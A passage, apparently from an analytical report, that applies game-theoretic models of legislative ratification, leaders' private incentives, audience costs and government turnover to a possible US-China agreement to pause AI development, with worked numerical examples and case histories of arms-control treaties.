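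The legislature's effect also depends on which issue it disagrees about. A negotiator gains from a legislature that is more extreme on the issue the countries dispute. If the legislature instead objects to something the countries already agree on, the other side can win it over with concessions on that issue, which do nothing for the negotiator. Suppose Washington and Beijing disagreed about the length of a pause but agreed on light inspections. By this reasoning, a Senate that wanted an even shorter pause would strengthen an American president who wanted a short one, while a Senate that cared mainly about stricter inspections would weaken him.

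### Agreements that fail at home

Legislatures sometimes reject signed agreements, though no sensible negotiator would sign one if everyone knew that a legislature would reject it. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, because the leader wanted to keep the promise and could not. In voluntary defection, a state breaks its promise because it gains by doing so, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

Iida's *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?* (1993) showed that ratification can fail when a government is unsure what its own legislature will accept. If the government knows and only foreigners are unsure, the constraint may or may not improve the bargain, but it does not make ratification difficult. Even when ratification can fail, the constrained negotiators may still do better on average than they would have done without a legislature.

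Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that A's legislature will accept a share of 0.6 and a 10 percent chance that it will insist on 0.9, and neither government knows which. Agreeing on 0.6 gives A an expected 0.54 and B an expected 0.36, with a product of 0.194. The legislature is certain to approve 0.9, but the product is then only 0.09, so the governments sign at 0.6. One time in ten the legislature rejects the deal and both governments get nothing, but A's expected 0.54 is still more than the 0.5 it would get with no legislature.

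A single actor with fixed and consistent goals never signs an agreement in good faith and then refuses to ratify it, unless it learns something new before the vote. A model with a legislature can predict a failed ratification even when no new information arrives after the signing, and this is the clearest change that a legislature makes to the model's predictions. The result depends on domestic actors having different information. In *Involuntary Defection in Two-Level Games* (1996), Iida concludes that incomplete information about domestic actors is crucial to understanding failed ratifications, and that political institutions affect bargains through the information they reveal.

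Foreign governments are usually even less well informed. According to Putnam, the negotiators at Bonn were usually wrong about one another's domestic politics. This ignorance gives each side a reason to exaggerate how tough its own legislature is and to doubt what the other side says about its legislature. In Tarar's model, incomplete information can produce the opposite of what Schelling predicted, and in one equilibrium delay leaves both countries worse off than if neither had a legislature. A leader who wants to break a promise can also blame the legislature, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether the legislature was responsible.

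### What ratification costs a dove

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) argue in *The Ratification Premium* that doves as well as hawks can make peace with a rival, but that a dove has to make more concessions to get the legislature's approval. This qualifies the common saying that only Nixon could go to China, which means that a hawk can make peace because nobody suspects him of weakness.

Their model has a president, a senator whose vote decides whether an arms treaty passes, and an endorser, who is a second senator with defence expertise. The president and the endorser know whether the rival country will honour the treaty, but the deciding senator does not. A hawkish president would sign only if the rival were going to comply, so the senator can infer compliance from the signature. A very dovish president might want to cut weapons even if the rival cheated, so the senator cannot draw the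 same inference. That president needs the endorser's support, and the endorser can demand more military spending elsewhere in exchange.

The endorsement is believable even though the president has paid for it, because the deciding senator can see the size of the payment. An endorser who knew that the treaty was unsafe would demand a much larger one.

Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of agreements with Moscow, chosen so that the terms and the international conditions within each pair were similar.

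| Agreement | President | Main concessions at home | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon, Republican | New submarines and bombers, which his administration already wanted | The Senate approved both parts by 88 to 2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter, Democrat | A rise in defence spending of about 4 percent | Carter withdrew the treaty |
| SORT, 2002 | George W. Bush, Republican | Very little | No senator voted against |
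| New START, 2010 | Obama, Democrat | $85 billion for nuclear modernisation over ten years | The Senate approved by 71 to 26 |

Carter had asked for a 3 percent increase in defense spending, but Senator Sam Nunn, whose endorsement of SALT II he needed, wanted 4 to 5 percent. Carter announced about 4 percent on 12 December 1979. Later that month the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, which ended any hope of ratifying the treaty. Obama offered $80 billion for the nuclear weapons complex when he submitted New START in May 2010, and added $4.1 billion after Republicans gained seats in that year's midterm elections. Senator Jon Kyl, whom the administration had courted for more than a year, still withdrew his support, and Senator Bob Corker endorsed the treaty in his place.

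The archives and interviews behind these cases are good evidence that the payments were real and that both presidents made them reluctantly. But there are only four cases, and the pairs do not match perfectly. Bush could rely on inspections that an earlier treaty had already established, while Obama had to defend a new system. Russia had also invaded Georgia between their two treaties. Kreps and colleagues list fifteen major arms agreements since 1945. All nine that Republican presidents signed won approval, as did four of the six that Democrats signed, a difference that they do not consider statistically significant.

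The cases also provide little evidence about Schelling's conjecture, because the foreign country in the model has a fixed minimum and does not bargain. A hawkish senator might have extracted concessions from Moscow instead of from the president. Kreps and colleagues answer that a senator can always demand more after the treaty is signed.

One result changes a prediction of the single-actor model. In the model, more dovish people want to spend less on their own country's forces, whatever the rival spends, so a single-actor state that became more dovish would spend less. Adding a Senate can reverse this. Suppose, in numbers of our own, that the deciding senator will accept a cut of 10 and the endorser a cut of only 6. A moderately dovish president whom the senator trusts gets the full 10. A very dovish president, whom the senator does not trust without the endorser's support, signs the same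 cut of 10 but has to promise 4 in new spending on weapons that the treaty does not cover. The real cut is then 6, so the more dovish president leaves the country with more weapons. A single-actor model cannot reproduce this, because a single actor never has to convince itself that its own reports are honest.

If the same mechanism worked for AI, a president known for wanting to slow development might have to promise more military AI, or more government computing power, to get a pause through the Senate. A greater fear of losing control never turns a pause into a race in Roussel and colleagues' model, but with a Senate to win over, it could lead to more racing in areas the agreement didn't cover. Nobody has shown this for AI, and it could not happen if the pause were so broad that the president had nothing left to offer.

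*In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) models agreements that a government can renegotiate after an election, when only a hawk can credibly threaten to walk away. If voters look ahead when choosing between candidates, this leverage can lead hawks to reject deals that would benefit both countries, and in extreme cases to accept worse deals than doves would.

### Who would have to approve an AI agreement

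The models of racing, restraint and agreement by Abraham and colleagues, Roussel and colleagues, and Gan have no ratification stage. Adding one to Gan's monitored pause would be simple. With the least monitoring that works, each country gains about 0.64 at the start, so a legislature that insisted on more would rule the pause out. A higher monitoring cost also rules it out in his single-actor version. Adding a vote on fixed terms, with everyone's views known, would therefore be equivalent to changing a parameter. To get a prediction that such a change could not produce, a modeller would have to make the government unsure how the legislature would vote.

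In the United States, the number of votes an agreement needs depends on its form. A treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate, so thirty-four of the hundred senators can block it. An executive agreement avoids that rule. Nixon submitted one part of SALT I as an executive agreement that needed only a simple majority in each chamber, and it passed 88 to 2 in the Senate and 329 to 7 in the House. Other executive agreements rest on the president's authority alone. Kreps and colleagues expect presidents to prefer executive agreements as the parties move further apart, because a polarised Senate makes ratification harder.

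The choice of route is public, so its effect could be measured. The same president and the same Senate should produce more agreements, or agreements that require fewer concessions, when a simple majority is enough. Having a choice may also weaken the American bargaining position. A president who says that sixty-seven senators will never accept an offer is less convincing if China knows he can use a route that needs only a simple majority.

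Congress would probably still matter. Kreps and colleagues note that agreements that skip formal ratification may need legislation to carry them out. A pause that let inspectors into private companies' data centres would probably need such legislation. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 also forbids the government from accepting militarily significant limits on American armaments without a treaty or an act of Congress. It is unclear whether the act would cover limits on civilian AI systems. An agreement that rested on one president's authority would also be easier for the next president to leave.

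China's constitution gives the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress the power to ratify treaties. The Communist Party controls that committee, so an open refusal is very unlikely. The people who could block a deal are more likely to be in the party leadership, the armed forces or the ministries that oversee technology, and they would do it before a vote. Putnam's broad definition of ratification covers them, but a foreign negotiator could not easily find out who they were or what they would accept.

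Putnam expects an entrenched dictatorship to bargain from a weaker position, because its diplomats cannot credibly say that domestic pressure prevents them from accepting a bad deal. On that view, the United States would have the advantage over China. But the secrecy of Chinese politics also makes it hard for Washington to judge whether a Chinese promise has the support it needs at home, and in Tarar's model, uncertainty about domestic support reverses Schelling's prediction.

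Each country may also try to influence the other's legislature or officials. Putnam thinks foreign pressure often strengthens the people at home who already agree with it, as it did in Bonn, but is more likely to cause a backlash when it comes from an adversary. Chinese appeals to the Senate to approve an AI treaty might well reduce the number of senators who vote for it. If so, the terms the Senate will accept depend on China's actions, and a modeller cannot solve the domestic game first and then insert the answer into the international one.

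The United States and China have so far made no AI agreement that would need ratification. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular exchange that it calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). The next exchange is due by November. China's statement calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue (Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*). Neither government's description includes a limit on AI development, and governments do not normally need a legislature's consent to hold talks.

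Putnam points out that the chief negotiator, like the legislature, can veto an agreement. He cites evidence that perhaps 80 percent of the American public and the Senate would have accepted the Treaty of Versailles with certain reservations, which Britain and France were willing to allow. President Wilson refused the compromise, telling the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing." Four days after the AI dialogue was announced, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* that Trump had promised not to hold the technology back. If he means it, the Senate's views on a pause will not matter while he is in office.

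## Leaders with private stakes in conflict and office

Leaders who can veto an agreement may do so for private reasons. A conflict may bring them wealth or glory that ordinary citizens do not share, or they may expect to lose office if they look weak. Economists call it an agency problem when people who act for others have goals of their own and the others cannot fully control them. The best-known models of such leaders concern war and military crises, so the applications to AI below are our own inferences.

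### Leaders who gain more from war than their countries do

In *Political Bias and War* (2007), Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli describe two countries that might go to war. In each, one decision-maker, such as a monarch, a president or the median voter, has the final say. Both sides know the odds of winning. War breaks out if either side wants it, but one country can pay the other to keep the peace.

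War destroys wealth, so two countries that avoid it have more to divide. Jackson and Morelli prove that if both leaders weigh gains and losses as their countries do and the deal is enforceable, some payment will prevent war. This holds for any level of wealth, any amount of damage and any odds of winning. A single-actor model in which states care only about their wealth gives the same result.

The prediction can fail if a leader's share of the gains from war exceeds the leader's share of the losses. Jackson and Morelli call the ratio of the two shares political bias. A leader who owns 1 percent of the country's wealth and would take 4 percent of any spoils has a bias of 4.

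In one of their examples, each country has a wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. War destroys 10 percent of each country's wealth, and the loser also gives up 40 percent of its wealth to the winner. Each country therefore expects to gain 20 and lose 30 from a war. A leader with a bias of 1 would not attack, and would pay up to 10 to prevent a war. A leader with a bias of B weighs 20 × B against 30, so any bias above 1.5 makes war attractive. That leader will accept peace if paid at least 20 − 30/B.

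| Leader's bias | Smallest payment that buys peace | Result if the rival's leader is unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None needed | Peace without a payment |
| 2 | 5 | Peace for a payment of 5 |
| 3 | 10 | Peace for a payment of 10 |
| 4 | 12.5 | War |

In the last row, which we calculated from the published formulas, the war destroys 20 in total and still no payment prevents it.

Citizens may nevertheless want a biased leader. With a bias of 3, their leader can collect 10 from an unbiased rival without going to war. If both countries choose such leaders, they go to war and each loses 10 on average. Jackson and Morelli find that when both countries choose freely, at least one picks a biased leader.

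Citizens may even accept some risk of war. Suppose they choose a leader before they know whether the winner will take 40 or 60 percent of the loser's wealth. If it is 60, a leader with a bias of 3 goes to war, while one with a bias of 2 collects 10. If it is 40, the leader with a bias of 3 collects 10 and the other only 5. By our calculation, citizens do better with the more biased leader as long as the chance of 60 percent being taken is below 20 percent. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat*, which extends the model to leaders who stay in power for a long time, concludes that a country able to choose its leader will always pick one biased towards war.

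Whether a leader's bias changes the single-actor prediction depends on which preferences the baseline allows states to have. If states care only about wealth, they never fight when they can enforce a payment, so the war in the last row is a changed prediction. But a unitary state that valued wealth taken from others four times as much as its own would also fight. Once the leader is in place, the citizens make no decisions, so the leader's payoffs can stand in for the state's. A baseline that lets states value gains and losses differently can therefore represent the bias by changing a parameter.

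The choice of leader is harder to reproduce with a single actor, because a single actor cannot hand a decision to someone with different goals. It could still extract the same payment if it had another way to commit to fighting unless paid.

Jackson and Morelli mention the possibility of paying a leader directly but do not work it out. The leader who owns 1 percent of the country's wealth and takes 4 percent of the spoils expects to gain 0.8 from war and lose 0.3. A personal payment of 0.5 would therefore buy the same peace as a payment of 12.5 to the whole country. The rival would gladly pay the smaller amount, and so would the leader's own citizens, who expect to lose 10 from the war. No single-actor model predicts this difference between the two payments, because in such a model it does not matter who in the country receives the money.

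### What a biased leader would do in an AI race

Roussel and colleagues' model can easily accommodate a biased leader. In the lobbying example, a nation with a winner's advantage W of 0.7 and a loss-of-control cost C of 2 pauses if its equal rival pauses. Suppose its leader shares these values but would also get a private bonus from a safe win, worth as much as the win itself, so that a safe win is worth 2 to the leader. Halving all the leader's payoffs brings it back to 1 and gives a W of 0.85 and a C of 1. The threshold for pausing is now 1.20, which is above C, so the leader races whatever the rival does. The leader switches to racing when the bonus reaches about 0.75. A single state with the same W and C would also race, so the leader's bias changes only the model's parameters.

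Each state in Roussel and colleagues' model can only race or pause, so payments between states would be a new option. Suppose C is 3, W is 1 and the capability gap is 0.3, so that the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. By our calculation, the laggard gains only 0.026 times the value of a safe win by racing, while the frontrunner loses 0.217 times that value. The frontrunner could therefore pay the laggard enough to pause and still be better off. A private bonus for the laggard's leader would raise the payment required, but paying would remain worthwhile for the frontrunner until the bonus reached about 1.8 times the value of a safe win.

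This remedy requires an enforceable agreement. Without one, a payment can make war more likely by strengthening the recipient. Jackson and Morelli give an example in which a payment of 8 keeps the peace but a payment of 10 leads to war, because the extra wealth gives the recipient a much better chance of winning. A frontrunner that paid with advanced chips would run the same risk. Offering access to its markets, or a share of the profits from a system it had already built, would be safer.

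None of the models by Roussel and colleagues, Abraham and colleagues, Gan, or Katzke and Futerman gives leaders a private share of the gains from winning.

### Leaders who fear losing office

Democracies rarely fight one another, a pattern political scientists call the democratic peace. Jackson and Morelli suggest that it arises because democratic leaders are less biased. But Baliga, Lucca and Sjöström (2011), in *Domestic Political Survival and International Conflict*, find that half-democratic countries are less peaceful than dictatorships. They should be more peaceful if leaders become less biased as a country becomes more democratic.

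In their model, two leaders each choose to be aggressive or peaceful. Aggression reduces a leader's payoff by an amount that differs between leaders and that only that leader knows, but it adds a benefit μ if the rival is peaceful. A peaceful country with an aggressive rival loses d, which is larger than μ. A leader therefore has more reason to be aggressive when the rival is likely to be aggressive too.

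Citizens also differ in how much they dislike aggression. The median citizen wants to match the rival's choice of peace or aggression. A minority of hawks always wants aggression, and a smaller minority of doves always wants peace. Citizens support the leader only if they would have made the same choice, and the political system determines how much support the leader needs to stay in office, which is worth R to the leader.

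In a full democracy, a leader needs the median citizen's support to stay in power. In a limited democracy, the hawks alone can keep a leader in power, but the doves are too few to do so. A dictator stays in power whatever happens. The table applies these rules to an example of our own, with μ = 4, d = 6 and R = 1.

| Regime | When the leader loses office | Aggressive if the cost is below (20% chance of an aggressive rival) | Aggressive if the cost is below (80% chance) |
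|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship | Never | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Limited democracy | After staying peaceful against an aggressive rival | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| Full democracy | After failing to match the rival, in either direction | 3.8 | 6.2 |

The leader of a limited democracy is the most easily drawn into aggression, whether the rival is probably peaceful or probably aggressive, because voters there punish weakness but never punish attack. A full democracy is the most peaceful when its rival is probably peaceful, but becomes more aggressive than a dictatorship when its rival is probably aggressive. One leader's aggression also makes the other's more likely, so a warlike regime in one country makes both countries more likely to be aggressive.

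Baliga and colleagues make three assumptions that cannot all be true: higher costs of aggression are never more common than lower ones, the median citizen's cost is closer to d than to μ, and hawks outnumber doves. We derive from the first two that doves outnumber hawks. The ranking of the regimes holds without the first assumption, provided that the game still has only one equilibrium.

### The evidence on limited democracies

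Baliga and colleagues tested the model on disputes between pairs of countries from 1816 to 2000, counting threats and shows of force as well as wars. They scored each country on a 21-point scale of democracy and classed the middle third as limited democracies, a group that includes Britain for much of the nineteenth century and Germany at the start of the First World War. Their main analysis follows each pair of countries over time, so distance or an old enmity cannot explain the results.

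Pairs of limited democracies were the most likely to start a dispute, and pairs of full democracies were the least likely. By one statistical method, two dictatorships were 35 percent less likely to have a dispute than two limited democracies, and two full democracies were 95 percent less likely. By another method, the figures were 59 and 74 percent. The first method is clearly flawed because about 30 percent of the probabilities it predicted were negative.

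The data also fit the prediction that democracies turn hawkish when they face a dangerous rival. In estimates from the same flawed method, a dictatorship that becomes a full democracy is about 90 percent less likely to have a dispute with another full democracy, but only about 12 percent less likely to have one with a dictatorship.

The finding about limited democracies is convincing for the period before 1945 but much less so afterwards. In the data from 1946 to 2000, pairs of limited democracies still have the highest estimated risk, but only one of the five comparisons with other pairs is statistically significant. The pattern is clearer after 1984 but weakens again if the analysis starts in 1990, which leaves little data. The democracy scores are also an imperfect fit for the model because they rate a country's institutions and do not measure whether a hawkish minority could keep a leader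 in power.

Other theories can also explain the democratic peace. *Political Competition and the Initiation of International Conflict* argues that leaders who face strong opposition parties avoid attacking democracies because they could not defend such a war against criticism at home. Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder blame conflict on the unsettled years after a dictatorship begins to open up. Baliga and colleagues find that the data support either their own explanation or Mansfield and Snyder's, depending on which democracy scores count as limited democracy.

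By our test, the model is a parameter shift, because a single player whose payoffs depend on the regime reproduces everything the leaders do. If p is the chance that the rival is aggressive, a dictator is aggressive when the cost is below (1 − p) × μ + p × d. The leader of a limited democracy follows the same formula with R added to d, and the leader of a full democracy follows it with R also subtracted from μ. In our example, a limited democracy behaves like a dictatorship with a d of 7, and a full democracy like one with a μ of 3 and a d of 7.

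The domestic detail is still useful because a country's regime is public and determines which payoff changes and in which direction. The single-actor model alone gives no reason to expect trouble from half-democratic countries in particular. Regime type can also be measured, and researchers have used almost two centuries of data to test its effect.

### Voters who want to match China

An American president might lose votes by pausing while China raced, or by racing while China paused. We can add this to Roussel and colleagues' model by giving the president an office worth 0.1 of a safe win, which the president loses by not matching the rival's choice. The rivals are equal and W is 1.

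| C | What the rival does | President's choice without voters | President's choice with voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses | Race | Pause |
| 1 | Races | Race | Race |
| 10 | Pauses | Pause | Pause |
| 10 | Races | Pause | Race |

The same voters restrain a reckless president and push a cautious one into racing. In both cases the president ends up copying the rival, as a unitary state with a C of 3 would, so adding voters is again equivalent to changing a parameter.

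These results depend on voters punishing both mistakes. If they punished a president for falling behind China but forgave one who raced against a paused China, the United States would act like a limited democracy in Baliga and colleagues' sense. The reckless president would then always race, and the cautious one would still race if China did. The poll that Roussel and colleagues cite does not show whether Americans would punish both mistakes, because people who oppose building superintelligence before it is safe may still want their own country to race if China does.

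Voters would also have to know what China was doing, which would be difficult if its programme were secret, and react before the race was over. Roussel and colleagues' election-minded governing party is close to this idea but is not part of their model.

### Leaders who pay for backing down

Public opinion can also help a leader convince a rival. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), Fearon models a crisis between two leaders, each of whom can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down suffers a loss at home, called an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation continues.

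A threat is hard to believe if the leader can withdraw it without penalty, because a leader who would never fight can make the same threat. Suppose a leader demands a concession worth 10, and there is a 20 percent chance that the rival would give in to a believable threat. Otherwise the rival stands firm, and the leader must fight or withdraw. Fighting is worth 1 to a determined leader and −4 to a bluffer, who would rather withdraw.

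If a leader loses nothing by withdrawing, a bluff that the rival believes is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so every leader makes the threat and the rival learns nothing from it. If a leader who withdraws loses 3 at home, the bluff is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 3 = −0.4, so leaders who would be bluffing don't make the threat. A determined leader still expects 2.8 from making it. Only determined leaders make threats in this case, so the rival can believe them.

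In Fearon's model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, and he suggests that this gives democracies an advantage. But audience costs can also trap leaders. With an audience cost of 5, a bluffer who had already made the threat would rather fight than withdraw. If two leaders both commit themselves before learning how determined the other is, they can end up in a war that neither would have chosen at the start.

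The audience makes no decisions in this model, so each state is still one player, now with a penalty for backing down. A unitary state that feared for its reputation abroad could face the same penalty, and Fearon includes international audiences as well as domestic ones. Audience costs are therefore a parameter shift, unless the baseline model has no penalty for backing down. Adding them to that baseline does change the prediction, but the change comes from the penalty, regardless of who imposes it.

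Audience costs could be measured if we could work out their size from domestic facts. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, tries to explain their size instead of assuming it. In his model, citizens want to punish leaders for policies they would reject if they knew as much as their leaders do, and they learn about those policies from the opposition and the media. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* finds that a free press and the rules for appointing and removing the executive help determine how large the costs are. It also finds that higher audience costs encourage a country to start disputes but would make the world more peaceful overall, because they discourage its opponents from starting them.

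### Do audiences punish empty threats?

The best evidence for audience costs comes from surveys. In experiments reported in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) asked people to judge how a leader handled an imaginary crisis. Leaders lost support for making a threat and then backing down, and they lost more if the crisis had escalated further. Respondents complained of inconsistency, incompetence and lost credibility.

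Tomz did not compare this loss of support with the support a leader would lose by going to war. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011) points out that a leader who would lose even more support by fighting still has a reason to back down. In a similar experiment, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that audience costs shrank dramatically when the president could cite new information as the reason for backing down.

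Historical crises provide much less support for audience costs. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for them in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders usually kept their threats vague so that they could back down later. The public cared more about whether the policy was sensible than whether the leader had kept a promise. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader merely for failing to carry out a threat.

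An older case shows why the cause is so hard to identify. In 1898, when Britain and France confronted each other at Fashoda, on the Nile, the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, made it harder for himself to back down by publishing his government's uncompromising letters to France. The British public was already furious about the French advance, and members of his cabinet were pressing him to stand firm, so he would probably have suffered politically for giving way even without the audience costs that publishing the letters seems to have created.

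The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012. He studied a dozen crises between great powers and, according to the encyclopaedia article *Audience cost*, found no evidence that audience costs played a role.

Defenders of the theory reply that sensible leaders avoid threats they may have to withdraw, so historians are least likely to see the largest audience costs. Snyder and Borghard accept that the problem is real but answer that leaders do sometimes back down, and then we can see what happens to them. We find the historical objection persuasive. The surveys show that people dislike empty threats when a researcher draws attention to them, but they don't show that this dislike has decided real crises.

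### A public pledge to pause

A public pledge might still help two governments that want to pause but distrust each other. For equal rivals with a W of 1 and a C of 1, racing is the dominant choice. By our calculation, a leader who races instead of pausing gains 0.07 of the value of a safe win if the rival pauses and 0.22 if the rival races. If both leaders promise to pause for as long as the other country does, and each would lose 0.1 at home by breaking the promise, a mutual pause becomes an equilibrium, although a mutual race remains one. A unitary state with a C of 3 would behave the same way.

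An unconditional promise to pause would be much riskier. If breaking it lowered a leader's payoff by more than 0.22, the leader would pause even against a racing rival. A rival that had made no such promise would then race, and the leader would get a payoff of 0.06 instead of the 0.28 from a mutual race.

Fearon's theory and Tomz's experiments concern threats, but a pledge to pause is a promise. Chaudoin (2012), in *Promises or Policies*, used a survey experiment on trade agreements to test whether people care more about consistency or about the policy itself. People with strong views on trade reacted little to news that their leader had broken an agreement, while those without strong views minded more. If the same is true of AI, a pledge to pause would bind a leader least where people have strong opinions about AI.

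The public would also have to notice that the leader had broken the promise. It would probably notice the government openly restarting a large project, but not tolerating a secret one. Even a leader caught breaking the promise could claim that new intelligence showed China cheating, and Levendusky and Horowitz's results suggest that many voters would accept this.

China would also have to believe that an American leader would face audience costs for breaking a promise. Snyder and Borghard argue that authoritarian leaders often misunderstand how democratic politics constrains their opponents. Americans would find it just as hard to tell whether the Communist Party would punish a Chinese leader who broke a promise.

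Audience costs are more useful in Gan's monitored pause, which depends on the threat to restart if the rival cheats. That threat is not credible when a race is very likely to end in catastrophe. If the risk were 80 percent and Gan's other example numbers stayed the same, joining the race would be worth −0.2 and waiting would be worth 0.6, so a leader would prefer to wait. A leader who had promised voters to restart, and would lose more than 0.8 by breaking that promise, would restart, which would give the rival a reason not to cheat. But if the rival cheated anyway, the promise would force the leader into a race that would probably end in catastrophe. Gan's model includes no such promise, though lowering the value of waiting in his single-actor version would have the same effect.

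Public promises can also hinder a pause. Trump has promised not to hold AI back, and audience cost theory predicts that he would lose support at home if he signed an agreement that did. Snyder and Borghard's evidence suggests that he would lose little if his supporters had come to want the agreement.

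## Governments that change hands

A leader who promises to pause AI development can keep the promise only while in office. A rival that expects the next government to drop the deal has less reason to comply today.

### A deal that may not outlive the government

Suppose two countries play a prisoner's dilemma every year, each choosing whether to race or hold back. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races while the other holds back gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. As in Abraham and colleagues' repeated game, each country can hold back and threaten to race forever if the other races.

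The threat deters cheating if the countries care enough about the future. Let δ be the weight a country puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's. Cheating raises its payoff by 2 this year (5 instead of 3) and lowers it by 2 in every later year (1 instead of 3). The later losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today, which is at least the gain of 2 when δ is at least 0.5.

Now let q be the chance each year that a new government ends the deal for good. Next year's restraint has value only if the deal survives, so it counts with a weight of δ(1 − q) instead of δ, and the condition becomes

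δ(1 − q) ≥ 0.5.

If δ is 0.6 and q is 0.25, the left side is 0.45 and both countries race, although they would hold back if their governments never changed. At this δ, the deal can hold only if q is at most about 0.17.

Two single actors with a δ of 0.45 would also race, so this kind of turnover has the same effect as lowering δ. The lower δ applies to both countries, because the deal ends for both if either government drops it. An American election can therefore make China less willing to hold back even if China's own leaders are secure.

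The electoral calendar is a measurable source for this shift. American presidential elections come every four years, which concentrates the risk on one date. By our calculation, with δ at 0.6, the deal holds only if each election has at most a 30 percent chance of ending it. If the risk were spread evenly across years, the deal could survive an annual risk of up to 17 percent, or 52 percent over a four-year term.

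Risk concentrated at an election does more damage because the temptation to cheat peaks in the year before the vote, when the deal's future is most in doubt. If both sides expect to race in that year, neither has a reason to hold back in the year before that, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year back to the signing. An election that could go either way, with a challenger who is 60 percent likely to leave the deal, would put the deal at the limit of what it can survive. A challenger's rise in the polls could therefore end an agreement before anyone had voted. Researchers could test this by comparing the dates of polling shifts with the dates when agreements broke down.

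### A successor who wants different terms

A new government may also demand better terms instead of leaving. Wolford (2012), in *Incumbents, successors, and crisis bargaining*, treats turnover as a commitment problem, in which a government cannot bind its successor to a settlement that both sides would like to last. His model is about crises that can end in war. It assumes that a leader's survival in office depends on the bargain the leader gets, and that the next leader may be more or less willing to fight than the current one and can renegotiate.

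The rival then has a stake in who governs. If a resolute successor is waiting, the rival may make concessions it could otherwise avoid, to keep a weaker incumbent in power. If the likely successor is weaker than the incumbent, the rival may attack to hasten the change. In the later model of *Wars of Succession* (Wolford 2018), a rival may even attack a leader it knows to be peaceful, because a decisive war can protect a settlement from a hawkish successor.

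In a single-actor model, no value of δ leads a rival to make concessions to keep one of the state's leaders in office. Adding domestic actors therefore changes the prediction, though the prediction is about war rather than AI. If the same logic held for AI, China might offer a cautious American president easier inspections shortly before an election, or speed up its own programme to secure a lead before a hawk took over.

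The chance of a hostile successor does not always weaken a deal. In Buisseret and Bernhardt's *Reelection and Renegotiation* (2018), a foreign government pays a domestic one to carry out a project, an election follows, and the winner inherits the agreed payment as the starting point for new talks. If the deal does not affect the election, the two governments sign whenever the project is worth more to them together than it costs at the time, whatever they believe about the next government.

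Turnover is harmless there because the foreign government pays only when the project goes ahead, so each side gets its return at once. In our repeated game, each side gives something up in every year of restraint and benefits only in later years. *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* (Mattes 2023) explains that cooperation often requires costly adjustments, which countries accept only if they expect the gains to last. A pause that left expensive data centres idle would require such an adjustment. Paying a country for each month of verified restraint would make the pause less vulnerable to elections.

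The result changes when voters react to the deal. A government that favours the project may then sign at an immediate loss if the election is close enough, because a generous agreement encourages voters to keep the party that will preserve it. A hostile government may refuse a profitable agreement just before an election, because a good deal would help its friendlier opponents. Buisseret and Bernhardt also find conditions in which a more extreme opposition party weakens a friendly government's bargaining position, contrary to Schelling's conjecture that domestic constraints strengthen it. The extreme party is less likely to win, so the foreign government has less need to win voters over with a generous deal.

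### A successor who offers a fresh start

Turnover can also help countries cooperate. In McGillivray and Smith's *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (2000), countries play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and punish individual leaders rather than whole countries. If a leader cheats, the other country refuses to cooperate until a new leader takes office. Voters can therefore restore cooperation by removing the leader who cheated.

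With our payoffs, removing a cheat gains voters 2 in every later year. If δ is 0.6, that is worth 3 today, so they will do it if the cost of changing leaders, including any unrest, is no more than 3. A leader who expects this compares a gain of 2 from cheating with the loss of office in every future year. If office is worth v a year to the leader, restraint holds when

δ ≥ 2/(2 + v).

A leader who values office at 6 will keep the deal even with a δ of 0.25, half of what the ordinary threat requires. Voters may punish a leader for cheating even when they wanted the leader to cheat. If they lose less than 2 by removing the leader, they gain overall from the cheating and the removal together, but they still have to replace the leader to restore cooperation.

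The threshold falls only if voters can remove both leaders. A leader who is safe in office loses nothing personally by cheating, so that leader still cooperates only if δ is at least 0.5. McGillivray and Smith find no improvement over the single-actor model when one leader is unaccountable. On their account, American elections alone would not make an AI agreement with China easier to sustain. If a Chinese leader broke the agreement, the punishment could last until that leader left office, by which time the race might be over.

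A lower threshold looks the same as a more patient single actor, but a model with leaders also predicts that relations recover when a leader leaves, which a model without leaders does not predict. McGillivray and Smith give the example of Jordan, whose Arab neighbours cut off aid after King Hussein refused to impose sanctions on Iraq. When he died in February 1999, the Gulf states quickly offered money and trade, although his son changed few policies. The case is only an anecdote, and Jordan's neighbours may have had other motives, such as keeping a new king from falling.

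Re-election can discipline leaders in another way. Conconi and Sahuguet (2009), in *Policymakers' horizon and the sustainability of international cooperation*, show that leaders who serve limited terms but can be re-elected may cooperate more easily than leaders who govern forever. An earlier version, *Re-election Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation*, finds that fully efficient cooperation is possible only if leaders can be re-elected. An American president in a second term cannot be re-elected and so lacks this reason to keep an agreement.

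### What the successor wants

In Wolford's model, a new leader may want something different from the old one. McGillivray and Smith instead assume that everyone in a country, including the next leader, ranks the outcomes of the game in the same way, so a new leader differs from the old one only in having a clean record. Whether turnover threatens a deal or protects it depends largely on which of these assumptions a model makes.

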